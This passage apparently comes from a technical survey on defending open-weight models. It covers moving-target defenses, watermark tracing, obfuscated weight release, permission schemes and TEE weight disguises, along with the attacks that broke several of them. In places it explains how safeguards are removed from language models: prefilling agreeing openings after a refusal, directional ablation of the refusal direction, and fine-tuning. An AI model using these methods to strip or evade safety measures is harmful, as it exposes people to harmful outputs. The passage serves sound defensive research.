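A third design handles leaks one after another. In *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024), a company runs one version of a classifier on its server and replaces it whenever someone steals the weights. Ding and colleagues made the versions differ by adding artificial images to the training data, chosen so that each version learned different irrelevant features. They trained 50 candidates and selected eight to use in order, each time picking the one that best resisted attacks built on all the earlier versions.

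When an attacker used one stolen version at a time, adversarial examples made on it fooled a different version an average of 19% of the time for everyday photographs, 13% for skin cancer images and 2% for faces. On the photographs, an attacker who combined all seven earlier versions fooled the eighth 75.2% of the time. An input filter that recognizes attacks built on older versions cut this to 22.5%, but the filter works only on a server that the defender controls. Even then, the scheme assumes that the attacker doesn't have the weights of the version now in use.

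### Switching between models

Other defenders keep several models on a server and choose one at random for each request. Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017), in *MTDeep*, treat the choice as a game in which the attacker knows all the models but not which one will answer. Their figures for handwritten digits show how often an attack built on one network fooled each of the three:

| Network that answers | Attack built on the convolutional network | Attack built on the plain network | Attack built on the recurrent network |
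|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 88% | 52% | 25% |
| Plain | 64% | 98% | 62% |
| Recurrent | 64% | 76% | 90% |

Always using the convolutional network lets the attacker succeed 88% of the time. Choosing among the three networks with equal probability reduces the best attack's success rate to about 75%. The best mix against these three attacks uses the recurrent network two-thirds of the time and the convolutional one most of the rest, and the attacker still succeeds 71% of the time. Randomness can't do much better here because every attack works fairly often on at least two of the networks. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that even networks with different designs weren't as diverse as they needed, and that choosing uniformly at random can be worse than using a single model.

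Copies made from one base model have this problem too. *Morphence-2.0 (2022)* describes a server that generates a pool of models from one base and replaces the pool over time. Adversarial examples usually transfer well between models that share a base, so the system also trains some of them to resist attacks directly. A developer who fine-tunes a separate copy for each recipient would also start from one base.

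*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) was the first study to compare several such defenses under attack. The attackers tried to get malware past a detector on Android or Windows. The weaker kind of attacker saw only the detector's verdicts and used them to train several substitute models of different types. They then altered a malicious program until it fooled most of the substitutes before sending it to the real detector. This achieved high evasion rates with 100 or fewer training samples. New strategies designed against switching defenses raised evasion by up to 50% over earlier ones. Rashid and Such could also infer from the verdicts how a detector switched between its models and, in some cases, important settings of the defense.

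Comparing existing language models is a rougher test of whether variety protects against attacks. The 50 models that proved so vulnerable to prefilling shared that weakness even though they came from six providers and differed far more than per-user copies of one model are likely to.

### The attacker already has the target

All these defenses require that the attacker not have a copy of the system they are attacking. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018) state this condition for classifiers in *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*. The attacker may know one model perfectly, but a different model must be likely to respond, and the defender must keep some of the models secret. In safety removal, the model the attacker studies and the model that responds are the same file.

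The condition separates two goals with very different costs. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer gives 1,000 users different copies, and removing the safeguards from any one copy costs $200.

An attacker who wants to compromise all 1,000 users' systems, and whose work on one copy never helps with another, pays

1,000 × $200 = $200,000

With identical copies, a single $200 attack would have worked on every system, so the defense has made attacking them all 1,000 times as expensive. But an attacker who just wants a model that answers harmful requests needs only one unlocked copy, which still costs $200. They can then use it privately or publish it.

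The larger figure is also fragile. Suppose each successful attack has a 10% chance of working on any other copy. If r systems remain, one more attack removes the system it targets and about a tenth of the rest, which leaves

0.9 · (r − 1)

About 45 attacks, costing $9,000 in total, are enough to reach all 1,000 copies. So a transfer rate that would look excellent in the image experiments removes more than 95% of the extra cost.

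Unlocked models already spread this way. The models altered with the tool in the Financial Times test averaged up to about 3,700 downloads each, and most of those users did not need to attack a model themselves.

"Moving target" can also refer to a defense against outsiders. In 2025, Gilkarov and Dubin, in *AI-MTD*, scrambled the numbers in a model file and stored the instructions for restoring them on a separate service that gives them only to authorized users. Scrambling a 2,500-megabyte model took 0.1 seconds, compared with 18 seconds for encryption, and the system detected tampering in all 129 altered models tested, including language and audio models. It protects a file from theft and tampering in transit, but the recipient then rebuilds the original weights. In a public release, where everyone is an authorized user, an attacker could rebuild them too.

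### Mirrors and re-uploads

Even the benefit to other users lasts only while they keep separate copies. Many people don't get open models directly from the developer. They download a compressed version a volunteer made, install an application that includes a model, or use a copy their employer saved on a company server. Many open licenses allow this sharing.

Everyone who downloads the same re-uploaded model gets the same weights. If 900 of the 1,000 users in the example took their model from a single mirror, there would be at most 101 different copies in use. An attacker would start with the mirrored copy, because attacking it would cost $200 and reach 900 systems.

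The developer could forbid re-uploads and require everyone to register, but that would make the open release a restricted one and do little to stop anonymous copies. People create mirrors even when they don't intend to defeat the defense, because sharing one file is more convenient than downloading a new one each time.

### Protecting other people's deployments

Different copies are most useful to organizations that run an open-weight model as a service. Suppose a bank uses one to answer customers. An attacker can download the public version, search for a prompt that gets past its refusals, and send that prompt to the bank. Having the weights makes the search easier, and the bank sees only the finished attack. If the bank's copy behaves differently enough from the public one, the prompt may fail.

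This is the same problem as with the road signs, and the image results suggest that separately trained copies could help considerably. But those results are only indirect evidence about language models, and a bank that fine-tunes a public model starts from the same base as everyone else. The attacker can also test texts directly on the bank's service, as Rashid and Such's attackers did with the malware detectors. The bank can respond by limiting requests, watching for repeated attempts and changing its model, defenses that are lost when a model is released publicly.

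Different copies also slow the reuse of ready-made edits, as shuffled ones do, but a hobbyist can still download a whole unlocked model instead.

### Tracing a leak

A developer who gives each recipient a different copy may be able to tell whose copy an unlocked model came from. Zhang and colleagues suggested something related in their first paper: a seller might be able to trace an adversarial example back to a buyer, because the example exploits the peculiarities of the copy it was made on. Zhang, Fang and Chang mention a later framework for doing this. Tracing a leaked model is a different task because the evidence is the weights themselves.

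A developer could use the order of the hidden units as a serial number for each copy, but a recipient can erase it by shuffling the units again. If the developer used the order P and the recipient applies a uniformly random permutation Q, the new order QP is also uniformly random, whatever P was. It therefore contains no information about the recipient, and the model works as before.

Small random changes to the weights are harder to remove. Suppose the developer adds a secret vector of noise εᵢ to n of the weights in recipient i's copy. When an unlocked model turns up, the developer subtracts the original weights θ and computes a score for each recipient:

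scoreᵢ = (θ_leaked − θ) · εᵢ / ‖εᵢ‖

The recipient whose copy leaked scores about ‖εᵢ‖. Everyone else scores close to zero, with random variation of about ‖θ_leaked − θ‖/√n. If the developer marks a million weights and the attacker's fine-tuning then changes them ten times as much as the mark did, the source still scores about 100 times the random variation. If ten recipients average their copies before the same amount of fine-tuning, each still scores about 10 times the variation. An attacker could also shuffle the units, but the developer can line them up with the original using the same matching that defeats secret shuffles.

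This calculation assumes that the attacker's changes are independent of the mark. An attacker who wants to remove the mark could add a lot of noise, with some loss of quality, or distill the model into a new one with unrelated weights.

A successful trace identifies the account that downloaded the copy. That may be enough to deter a company that signed a contract, but an anonymous account reveals little about its owner. And if a recipient lawfully put their copy on a mirror, someone else may have unlocked it. Tracing also happens only after the unlocked model is in circulation.

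## Can a model be released in a form that runs but cannot be read?

An attack that cost at most 22 cents broke TaylorMLP, a prominent attempt to use software alone to release a model that runs but cannot be read. Even a scheme that hid the weights perfectly might not protect the model's safeguards, because an attacker can remove the safeguards without learning the original weights.

A weight release scheme publishes something other than the original weights that still lets people run the model, and it has to hide the weights from those people. Encrypting the file isn't enough. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a file format that encrypts each table of weights with its own key, but a user who has the keys can load the ordinary weights. This suits a company with a few approved customers. Like AI-MTD's scrambled files, it doesn't protect a public release, where everyone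 would need the keys, unless secure hardware keeps the keys out of users' reach.

### Turning a layer into a polynomial

Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Taylor Unswift*, designed TaylorMLP to protect developers' ownership and to prevent abuse, by which they mean both unethical and unlicensed commercial use. It changes the feed-forward layers, which compute

output = W₂ · f(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

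Write z for W₁x. Like MergeBarrier, TaylorMLP replaces f with a polynomial around a fixed reference point z₀. It uses a Taylor series, which is built from the derivatives of f at u = z₀ + b₁:

f(z + b₁) ≈ f(u) + f′(u) · (z − z₀) + f″(u)/2 · (z − z₀)² + …

The developer then takes four steps:

1. Run the first half of the layer on a large collection of text, and set z₀ halfway between the smallest and largest value of each hidden unit.
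2. Compute the derivatives of f at u, up to some order N.
3. Multiply each derivative into W₂. This gives the tables Θₙ = W₂ · diag(f⁽ⁿ⁾(u)/n!) for n from 0 to N, with b₂ added to the constant term.
4. Publish W₁, z₀ and the tables, and withhold W₂, b₁ and b₂.

For example, a layer might have one hidden unit, with f squaring its input, W₂ = 3, b₁ = 0.5, b₂ = 1 and z₀ = 1. The developer publishes the coefficients 7.75, 9 and 3. For z = 2, the user computes 7.75 + 9·1 + 3·1² = 19.75, the same as the original layer's 3 · 2.5² + 1. The functions in real models need more terms and never match exactly, but a few terms approximate them closely enough.

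Each extra term adds another large multiplication, which slows the model. Wang and colleagues consider the delay useful because people can try the slow version on their own data, then ask the developer for the real weights if they want to use the model at scale. Matching the original accuracy took four terms beyond the constant for Llama-3-8B and eight for Mistral-7B and Phi-2, which made the models 4.3, 8.7 and 3.9 times slower, respectively. Mistral still produced almost four tokens per second. That speed would frustrate a company with thousands of customers, but someone who wants a few harmful answers could still use the model.

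Wang and colleagues also claim that TaylorMLP prevents fine-tuning with low-rank adapters, because adapters need the original weights. To test resistance to fine-tuning, they replaced the hidden weights with random numbers and tried to restore them by training. After this training, Mistral averaged 7.8% on four question sets, compared with 46.1% for the original. When they tried to restore Llama-3-8B by distillation, its perplexity was about 257 instead of 12.7.

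These tests show that rebuilding a billion parameters from scratch is hard, but an attacker doesn't need to do that, because the published polynomial works and is differentiable. They can attach adapters to the attention layers or to W₁, which TaylorMLP leaves readable, or train the tables Θₙ directly. If training slowed by the same factor of 8.7, an attack that costs $200 on ordinary weights would cost about $1,740.

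Directional ablation doesn't require the hidden weights either. Its edit multiplies W₂ from the left, while TaylorMLP multiplies it from the right, so the two don't interfere:

Θₙ − r̂r̂ᵀΘₙ = (W₂ − r̂r̂ᵀW₂) · diag(f⁽ⁿ⁾(u)/n!)

The attacker applies the usual edit to each table, and the result is the TaylorMLP version of the ablated model.

### How the hidden weights came out

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, showed that the tables also give away the original weights. Every table contains the same W₂, multiplied by a different derivative of a publicly known function. Dividing one table's entry by another's cancels the weight:

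Θ₁ / (2Θ₂) = f′(u) / f″(u)

The attacker knows the left side, and the right side has a single unknown, u. In the example, the left side is 9/(2·3) = 1.5. Since f squares its input, f′(u)/f″(u) is u, so u is 1.5 and b₁ is 0.5. The hidden weight is 9/f′(1.5) = 3, and subtracting 3 · 1.5² from 7.75 gives b₂ = 1.

For the functions in real language models, a computer solves the equation numerically. The attacker can check the answer against many other equations, because any two derivatives give another one and every row of the tables repeats them. Llama models don't use the constants b₁, so u is the published z₀ and a single division is enough.

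Yang and colleagues converted six OPT and Llama 2 models, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, then attacked them and recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the hidden parameters to within 1% of their true values. On a 20-core computer without a graphics card, the attack took 20 seconds for the smallest model and less than 10 minutes for the largest. Renting a similar machine for that time would cost 1 to 22 US cents. The few failures came from rounding, in places where the ratio of derivatives changes too sharply to solve reliably.

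An attacker who only wants speed can skip the recovery. Because the tables differ only in how they scale each column, the attacker can read the ratios ρₙ between Θₙ and Θ₁ from a single row and compute

Θ₁ · [(z − z₀) + ρ₂(z − z₀)² + … + ρ_N(z − z₀)ᴺ]

plus the constant term. This replaces N large multiplications with one. In the example ρ₂ is 1/3, and 9 · (1 + 1/3) equals the 9 + 3 of the slow version.

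No reply from TaylorMLP's designers or repaired version seems to have appeared since. A repair would in any case help only future releases.

### Three definitions of security

Yang and colleagues blame the failure partly on the lack of a precise security goal, and they propose three. Each is defined as a game between a developer and an attacker. The developer trains weights W and publishes a transformed version W′, sometimes with a public key. A scheme is correct if running W′ gives the same outputs as running W, within some tolerance. It is secure if no efficient attacker wins with more than a negligible probability ε.

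**Resistance to weight recovery.** The attacker receives W′ and produces a guess W*. They win if W* is close enough to W:

distance(W*, W) ≤ δ

**Resistance to efficient inference** means that an attacker given W′ and a random input x cannot produce the right output with less computation than the released version needs. This goal makes sense only for schemes that deliberately slow the model down, such as TaylorMLP.

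**Indistinguishability of released weights.** The developer trains two different sets of weights, W₀ and W₁, on the same data, flips a coin and releases a transformed version of one. The attacker sees both originals and the release, and has to say which original it came from. Their advantage is

2 · |P(correct) − ½|

which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right.

Yang and colleagues prove that resistance to efficient inference implies resistance to weight recovery, because an attacker who could recover W with little compute could also run it at full speed. They also prove that indistinguishability implies resistance to weight recovery, because an attacker who recovers W can compare it with W₀ and W₁. Since TaylorMLP does not resist weight recovery, they conclude that it has none of the three properties.

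The proof's conclusion about efficiency holds only if recovering the weights and running them once takes much less time than one run of the slow version. The measured attack doesn't always meet this condition, because recovery takes minutes and the slow version can produce a short answer in seconds. An attacker still saves time by recovering the weights once and using them for many answers. The shortcut with the ratios ρₙ also wins the game as written, because it makes even a single run faster.

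A deeper problem with indistinguishability is that nearly any scheme that works will fail it. A correct release must give the same probabilities as the model it came from, and two separately trained language models almost always give measurably different probabilities on some text. The attacker can therefore run W₀, W₁ and the release on that text and see which model the release matches. Indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic ideal with a similar name, avoids this problem by comparing only programs that compute the same function.

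A scheme can resist weight recovery without protecting anything useful. Suppose a developer trains a model from a random start and shuffles its n hidden units before release. An attacker without an outside reference has about a 1 in n! chance of guessing the original order, because every order is equally likely. This scheme resists weight recovery, yet fine-tuning removes the safeguards in exactly as many steps as before.

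### Asking permission for every request

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) proposes a model that anyone can download but that works properly only with the owner's permission. The name stands for open-access, monetizable and loyal. People run the model on their own machines, the owner can charge for each use, and a built-in check enforces the owner's rules before the model produces an answer.

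For each request x, the user sends the owner a code h(x) computed from it. If the owner approves, they use a secret key k to create a token

p = σ(h(x), k)

that works only for that request. With a valid token the model answers normally, and without one it gives poor answers. The simplest version would verify the token and then run the ordinary model, but an attacker could delete the verification. The check therefore has to be so entangled with the model's calculations that removing it ruins them. Cheng and colleagues compare several ways to achieve this, and one that settles for detecting misuse.

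| Route | How it works | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Software obfuscation | Spreads the check through the model and disguises it | Attackers failing to understand the code, with no proof that they will |
| Secure hardware | Decrypts and runs the weights inside a protected area after checking the token | The chip's manufacturer |
| Homomorphic encryption | Computes on encrypted data, so that only the owner can decrypt the answer | Standard cryptographic assumptions, at roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times the computation |
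| Hybrid | Protects a small core with hardware or cryptography and obfuscates the rest | Every one of its parts |
| Fingerprints (OML 1.0) | Leaves the model usable without permission and helps to identify violators later | Detection and financial penalties |

Their security games cover copying the model and forging tokens, and they prove limits on what any scheme can achieve. An attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited approved answers can always train a copy. The number of approved answers needed to train a copy grows with the model's complexity and with 1/ε², where ε is the error the attacker will accept, so halving that error takes about four times as many answers.

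According to another theorem, indistinguishability obfuscation would make OML possible. The argument is only a sketch, since it assumes that some version of the program hides the check, which is close to the result to be proved. Such obfuscation is also far from practical today. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 11.6 gigabytes for an obfuscated program that just checks whether 32 bits are all 1.

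OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues built, trains the model to give secret responses to secret prompts. The platform sends these prompts to public services that might be using the model without reporting it. If a service fails to report a fraction α of its requests, n such tests catch it with probability

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

If a service hid 5% of its traffic, 100 tests would have a 99.4% chance of catching it. A 7-billion-parameter model could hold about 1,000 fingerprints with little loss of accuracy.

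This calculation assumes that the service can't suppress the secret responses. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery, Contente and colleagues, a team that includes several of OML's designers, attacked ten fingerprinting methods. The attacks defeated every fingerprint test for eight methods, 94% of tests for the ninth and 65% for the tenth, while the models stayed useful. In one simple attack, the service skips the few most likely tokens at the start of each reply, because a memorized response is usually the most likely continuation.

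Fingerprints were meant to enforce licenses. They don't stop anyone from removing safeguards, and the platform can't test a model that someone runs privately. The routes that require permission could in theory block harmful requests one at a time, but only if h(x) reveals each request to the owner, and users would then lose the privacy that made local use attractive.

### Hiding an ability instead of the weights

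A newer scheme leaves every weight readable but hides how to rearrange some of them. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes models with 180 million and 650 million parameters that were trained to work in two arrangements. The public arrangement behaves like an ordinary language model. A secret key swaps attention heads and hidden units between layers, affecting about 5% of the parameters, to produce a second arrangement with extra abilities. Unlike an ordinary shuffle, this swap is meant to change what the model computes, so the developer has to train both arrangements from the start. Training the second can add as little as 5% to the pretraining computation.

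In normal use, the smaller model recalled all 400 invented biographies it had learned when given the key, and none without it. El Feghali and colleagues then fine-tuned the public arrangement on half of the biographies, and it still recalled none of the others after 100 passes through the data. With only part of the key applied, the model gave almost no correct answers until more than 90% of the key was right.

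Invented biographies are an easy case for the defender, because knowing one person's made-up salary doesn't help anyone infer another's. Dangerous knowledge is more connected, and an attacker may be able to add it to the public arrangement by training on published texts, without finding the key. The key may also be easier to find than the partial-key test suggests. The secret arrangement also handles ordinary English, so an attacker could score guesses on any English text and look for small improvements in the loss, which could appear long before the model gets any biography right. El Feghali and colleagues didn't test this kind of structured search, and they acknowledge having no cryptographic proof.

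### A definition for safety removal

Yang and colleagues' definitions concern whether an attacker can recover the weights, run the model faster or identify where a release came from. Someone who wants harmful answers may not need to do any of these, and none of the definitions covers safety removal.

Earlier work on fine-tuning partly defines resistance to safety removal. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) requires a defended model to resist harmful training, including on data the defender didn't use, while keeping its normal behavior. Preferably, the model should also remain trainable for harmless purposes. *Representation Noising* (2024) measures resistance by the smallest number of training steps needed for a successful attack, meaning one that pushes a harmfulness score past a threshold. Merely rescaling the weights can change that number, and neither definition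 covers attacks without training. Huang and colleagues add that the attacked model must keep its useful abilities, but they exclude attackers who delete or bypass the protected part.

The following definition is a new sketch and doesn't come from any of these papers. The developer publishes W′, and the attacker receives it along with everything needed to run it. With a total budget t for computing, data and labor, the attacker produces a program P. Let U measure performance on useful tasks, and let H be the share of harmful requests, from a set the attacker hasn't seen, that a program answers competently. The attacker wins if

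U(P) ≥ U(W′) − δ and H(P) ≥ φ

The scheme resists safety removal up to budget t if no attacker with a budget of t or less wins with probability above ε. P can be any program, such as a fine-tuned copy, a distilled model, an edited polynomial or a few lines of code around the untouched release. The definition does not depend on whether the attacker learns W.

Prefilling therefore counts as a win for P, because P can run the released model and, whenever it refuses, try again by starting its reply with openings from a list that agree to the request. P could probably beat most current open-weight models this way, however well a scheme hid their weights.

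Resisting safety removal is also usually harder than resisting weight recovery. If recovering W takes r units of compute and removing the safeguards from W takes s, an attacker with r + s units can do both. A scheme that withstands safety removal by that attacker must therefore prevent weight recovery with r units. But a scheme can prevent weight recovery without preventing safety removal, as the shuffled model shows.

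The budget t means little without a comparison. If an equally capable model without safeguards is already public, the attacker can win by downloading that model and submitting it as P. Jain and colleagues address a similar problem in model theft, where part of a model sits on an untrusted device. They call the split safe if having that part helps an attacker rebuild the model no more than querying the model would. A comparable test for safety removal would measure how much W′ reduces the resources needed to get a capable, harmful model, compared with the least resource-intensive way of getting one without W′.

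## Does obfuscation hold when secure hardware keeps the key?

Keeping the key in secure hardware has not made disguised weights safe so far. The hardware is slow, so the disguise has to be simple enough for it to remove with little computation, and attackers have repeatedly found the patterns that such disguises leave behind. Most of this research concerns the theft of a company's private model, and only part of it applies to safety removal.

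### Splitting the work

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a chip that the device's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Intel's SGX and Arm's TrustZone are common examples. Running a whole language model inside one is usually impractical because these TEEs have little memory and no graphics processor. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) puts TrustZone's secure memory at 16 to 64 megabytes, while one matrix from one layer of Llama-3 8B takes 224 megabytes in the number format the paper's calculation needs. In *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT2-XL took 23 seconds per input when run entirely inside SGX.

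Designers therefore split the work. The TEE holds a secret key and does the light steps, such as normalization, while an ordinary graphics processor multiplies by disguised weights. Write a layer's input x as a row of numbers, so that each column of the weight matrix W produces one output. The graphics processor holds a disguised matrix W̃ and computes xW̃, and the TEE then uses the key to turn the result back into the right answer:

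recover(xW̃) = xW

For example, let W have the columns (1, 3) and (2, 4). For the input (1, 1), the outputs are 4 and 6. The developer multiplies the first column by 10 and the second by 5, swaps them, and gives the columns (10, 20) and (10, 30) to the graphics processor, which returns 30 and 40. The TEE divides these by 5 and 10, swaps them back and gets 4 and 6.

A much stronger disguise would add a large random number to every weight. With R as the table of random numbers, W̃ = W + R, and the TEE recovers the answer from

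xW = xW̃ − xR

But computing xR takes as many multiplications as computing xW, so the TEE could do the original calculation with no more multiplications. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, call this construction self-defeating. They found that seven published schemes all use one or more of four disguises that take less computation. The table gives the TEE's work for one input and an n × n matrix, where the full calculation takes n² multiplications.

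| Disguise | Weights on the graphics processor | How the TEE recovers xW | Work for the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled columns | WΠ | Reorders the outputs | No arithmetic |
| Scaled columns | WD | Divides each output by its factor | n divisions |
| Sparse mask | W + S | Subtracts xS | One multiplication per nonzero entry of S |
| Low-rank mask | W + ABᵀ | Subtracts (xA)Bᵀ | 2nr multiplications |

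In the last row, A and B are thin matrices with r columns each, as in a low-rank adapter. If n is 4,096 and r is 1, the TEE does 8,192 multiplications instead of almost 17 million.

NNSplitter, an early example from 2023, uses a sparse mask that alters about 0.002% of the weights so that the model stops working, and keeps the correct values in the TEE. In a model with 100 million weights, that is about 2,000 corrections. The other weights stay visible, and *TEESlice* (2024) warns that they reveal a great deal. Zhou and colleagues later confirmed this on an image classifier. Training directly on the NNSplitter weights gave an attacker only 1.94% accuracy, but an attack that first located the altered weights reached 90.28%, compared with 90.44% for someone who had the true weights.

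### Directions that survive the disguise

In 2025, Wang and colleagues showed that shuffling and scaling fail even when combined if the attacker has a public model from which the private one was fine-tuned. Neither changes the direction of a column of weights, and fine-tuning barely changes it. On a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means perpendicular, fine-tuning moved a column by 0.0006 on average, while the nearest other column was 0.80 away.

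The ArrowMatch attack pairs each disguised column with the public column closest to it in direction. It then rescales the disguised column to the public one's length and briefly trains the result on less than 1% of the original task data. The Anchor-Guided Attack later applied the same idea to model merging.

ArrowMatch recovered at least 99.98% of the hidden order in the reported tests. Wang and colleagues tried it on five schemes and compared it with two reference attackers that had the same small training set. One had the true weights, and the other had only the public base model, as if the TEE had hidden everything. For an image classifier with 100 categories, the attacker with the true weights reached 92.76% accuracy, and the one with the base model reached 44.08%. ArrowMatch reached 89.89% against TransLinkGuard, a scheme that shuffles the weights.

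### ArrowCloak and its hardness argument

Wang and colleagues proposed a replacement, ArrowCloak, which changes the directions too. The developer first adds up many columns of the private matrix, with secret multipliers, to make a single mask vector v. Each column wᵢ then becomes

w̃ᵢ = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

where pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers, and the developer shuffles the columns at the end. The TEE can undo this cheaply because it needs only one extra product, xv, which it reuses for every column.

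The new disguise defeated ArrowMatch, cutting its accuracy to an average of 1.10 times that of an attacker with only the base model. With the disguise, GPT2-XL took 6.4 seconds per input, compared with 4.3 seconds for a split design that doesn't hide the weights.

Wang and colleagues also argued that nobody could undo ArrowCloak efficiently, because doing so amounts to solving "learning with errors" (LWE), the problem that Li and colleagues also invoked for MergeBarrier. In LWE, someone publishes a table of random numbers A and the results

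b = As + e (mod q)

and the challenge is to find the secret s. Here "mod q" means that numbers wrap around at q, and e stands for small random errors. Without the errors, ordinary algebra would find s.

Write W₀ for the public base weights, W for the private ones and H for ArrowCloak's whole secret transformation, so that W̃ = WH. Then

W₀ = W̃H⁻¹ + (W₀ − W)

This looks like an LWE problem in which W̃ is the public table, H⁻¹ is the secret and the change made by fine-tuning is the error.

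In August 2026, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* explained why ArrowCloak's resemblance to LWE does not prove that ArrowCloak is hard to break. A proof would have to turn an arbitrary LWE problem into an ArrowCloak problem. Anyone who could break ArrowCloak could then solve LWE, which experts believe is infeasible. Wang and colleagues instead rewrote ArrowCloak to look like LWE, which shows at most that a solver for LWE would also break ArrowCloak. ArrowCloak could still be easy to break, because easy problems are often special cases of hard ones. For example, no algorithm can solve every polynomial equation in whole numbers, but 2x = 6 is easy to solve.

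The rewriting also contains an arithmetic mistake. LWE uses whole numbers, so Wang and colleagues multiplied every matrix by the same large factor and rounded. This breaks the equation, even with wraparound, because a product of two scaled matrices is scaled twice, while the other side is scaled only once. With a factor of 8, for example, 2 · 3 = 6 becomes 16 · 24 = 48, but 16 · 24 is actually 384.

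Finally, LWE requires a random table and errors drawn independently of it. In ArrowCloak, both come from the same private weights. Wang and colleagues had checked only whether the fine-tuning changes followed a wide enough bell curve. Those conditions did not matter to the attack described next, which recovered the full column order of a BERT model whose 73 protected layers all met them.

### Removing the shared mask

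A faulty proof doesn't show that the scheme can be broken, so the same August paper also presents an attack, ArrowRevelio. The attack exploits the fact that every column gets a multiple of the same vector v.

Suppose the public columns are (1, 2, 1) and (2, −1, 1), fine-tuning left them unchanged, and the mask points along the third axis. The disguised columns might be (1, 2, 41) and (2, −1, 91). Both point almost along the third axis, and their cosine similarities to the two public columns are all between 0.41 and 0.46, which makes matching unreliable. But the disguised columns differ from each other almost entirely along the third axis, which reveals the mask's direction. After the attacker deletes the third number from every column, each disguised column points in the same direction as its public counterpart and is perpendicular to the other public column.

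The full attack has four steps:

1. Subtract the average column and find the direction û in which the disguised columns vary most. This is very nearly the direction of v.
2. Remove that direction from every public and disguised column, using w − (w · û)û, the same subtraction that directional ablation applies to refusal.
3. Match what remains by cosine similarity, using the Hungarian algorithm.
4. Estimate pᵢ and the amount of mask in each column by least squares, then subtract the mask and divide by pᵢ.

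The mask is easy to find because v is a sum of many columns and is therefore long. In the three models measured, the estimated direction was at most 0.032 degrees off.

ArrowRevelio recovered 99.92% to 100% of the hidden matching across six combinations of model and task. The three reconstructed text and image classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs. The attack took under 12 seconds for BERT. Unlike ArrowMatch, it needed no training data and did not have to run the protected model.

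A developer could use several mask vectors instead of one. The table shows the results for a BERT model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The second column compares the TEE's extra arithmetic with the computation needed to run all the protected multiplications inside the TEE.

| Mask vectors | TEE arithmetic | Columns matched | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 100% | 99.54% |
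| 64 | 12.5% | 100% | 95.53% |
| 128 | 25% | 100% | 90.02% |
| 256 | 50% | 100% | 74.43% |
| 512 | 100% | 99.98% | 48.05% |

With two possible labels, 48.05% is about what random guessing would give, so 512 mask vectors do protect the model. But with that many vectors, the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would without the graphics processor. These are operation counts, and measured times could differ, but they leave little room for a setting that protects the model and still saves the TEE much work. The attacker found the column order in every case. Extra mask vectors helped only because they covered more of each column, leaving less of the private weights to recover.

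### One weakness behind four disguises

By September 2026, designers and attackers had been answering each other one scheme at a time. Zhou and colleagues tried to settle the matter for the whole family. They proved that any efficient combination of the four cheap disguises, in any order, has the form

W̃ = (W + S + L) D Π

with one sparse mask S, one low-rank mask L, one set of scale factors D and one shuffle Π. The proof is a matter of tidying up. Two shuffles in a row make a single shuffle, two sets of scale factors multiply into one, and a sparse or low-rank mask is still sparse or low-rank after shuffling and scaling. Piling up more layers of disguise therefore creates nothing new, as long as the TEE's work stays small.

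All these combinations leave the column directions exposed. Shuffling and scaling never mix columns. A sparse mask alters too few entries to change a column's direction much. A low-rank mask can change it a lot, but only within r dimensions. If columns have 768 numbers and r is 2, the mask leaves the other 766 dimensions unchanged.

Their attack, Collapse, also exploits the regular key changes that some schemes use as a precaution. Each change gives the graphics processor another disguised version of the same weights. To line up two versions, the attacker takes k columns from each and counts how many independent directions they span together. If both sets come from the same original columns, the count is k + 2r, since each version's mask adds r directions. Every mismatched column adds one more. With 32 columns and r = 2, a perfect match gives 36 and a single mismatch gives 37. The attacker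 swaps columns until the count is as low as possible, then compares four aligned versions to separate the masks from the weights. Finally, the attacker matches the result to the public base model and fine-tunes it on at most 1% of the task data.

Unlike in a moving-target defense, changing the key more often can weaken the protection, because every version contains the same weights and gives the attacker another set of equations.

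Zhou and colleagues tested five published schemes and the full combination on ten pairings of model and task, with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Collapse's average accuracy ranged from 90.0% to 90.6% across the disguises, compared with 91.1% for an attacker with the true weights and 62.5% for one with only the public base model. They ran each test once and reproduced only the weight disguises, not the complete systems, but the results hardly varied. One of the broken schemes was LoRO, a low-rank mask. Less than a year earlier, *LoRO* (Xiong and colleagues, 2025) had presented it as secure and fast, with an average latency factor of 1.49, compared with 112 for running the model inside the TEE.

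They then proposed their own disguise, which does mix columns. Each released column combines two private ones, and a similar step mixes the rows. Collapse's average accuracy fell to 62.2%, about the level of an attacker who ignores the disguised weights, and the new scheme's running time was close to ArrowCloak's. But they state that they didn't adapt Collapse to the new scheme, and they claim no general security. ArrowCloak had looked almost as good in 2025, when its designers tested it only against the attack it was built to stop.

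Other designers are also adopting stronger mixing. *SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, combines repeated mixing of weight columns with repeated shuffles, and lets the data pass through several disguised layers before it returns to the TEE. Collapse has no reported result against SLIM. GroupCover, an older scheme, mixes columns within groups, but Zhou and colleagues point out that it groups columns by similarity. A public base model could therefore help an attacker guess which columns belong together.

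### Noise that repeats

Unlike the attacks described so far, a February 2026 attack by Saini and colleagues doesn't rely on a public base model at any stage. They studied the random noise that a TEE adds to data before sending it to the graphics processor.

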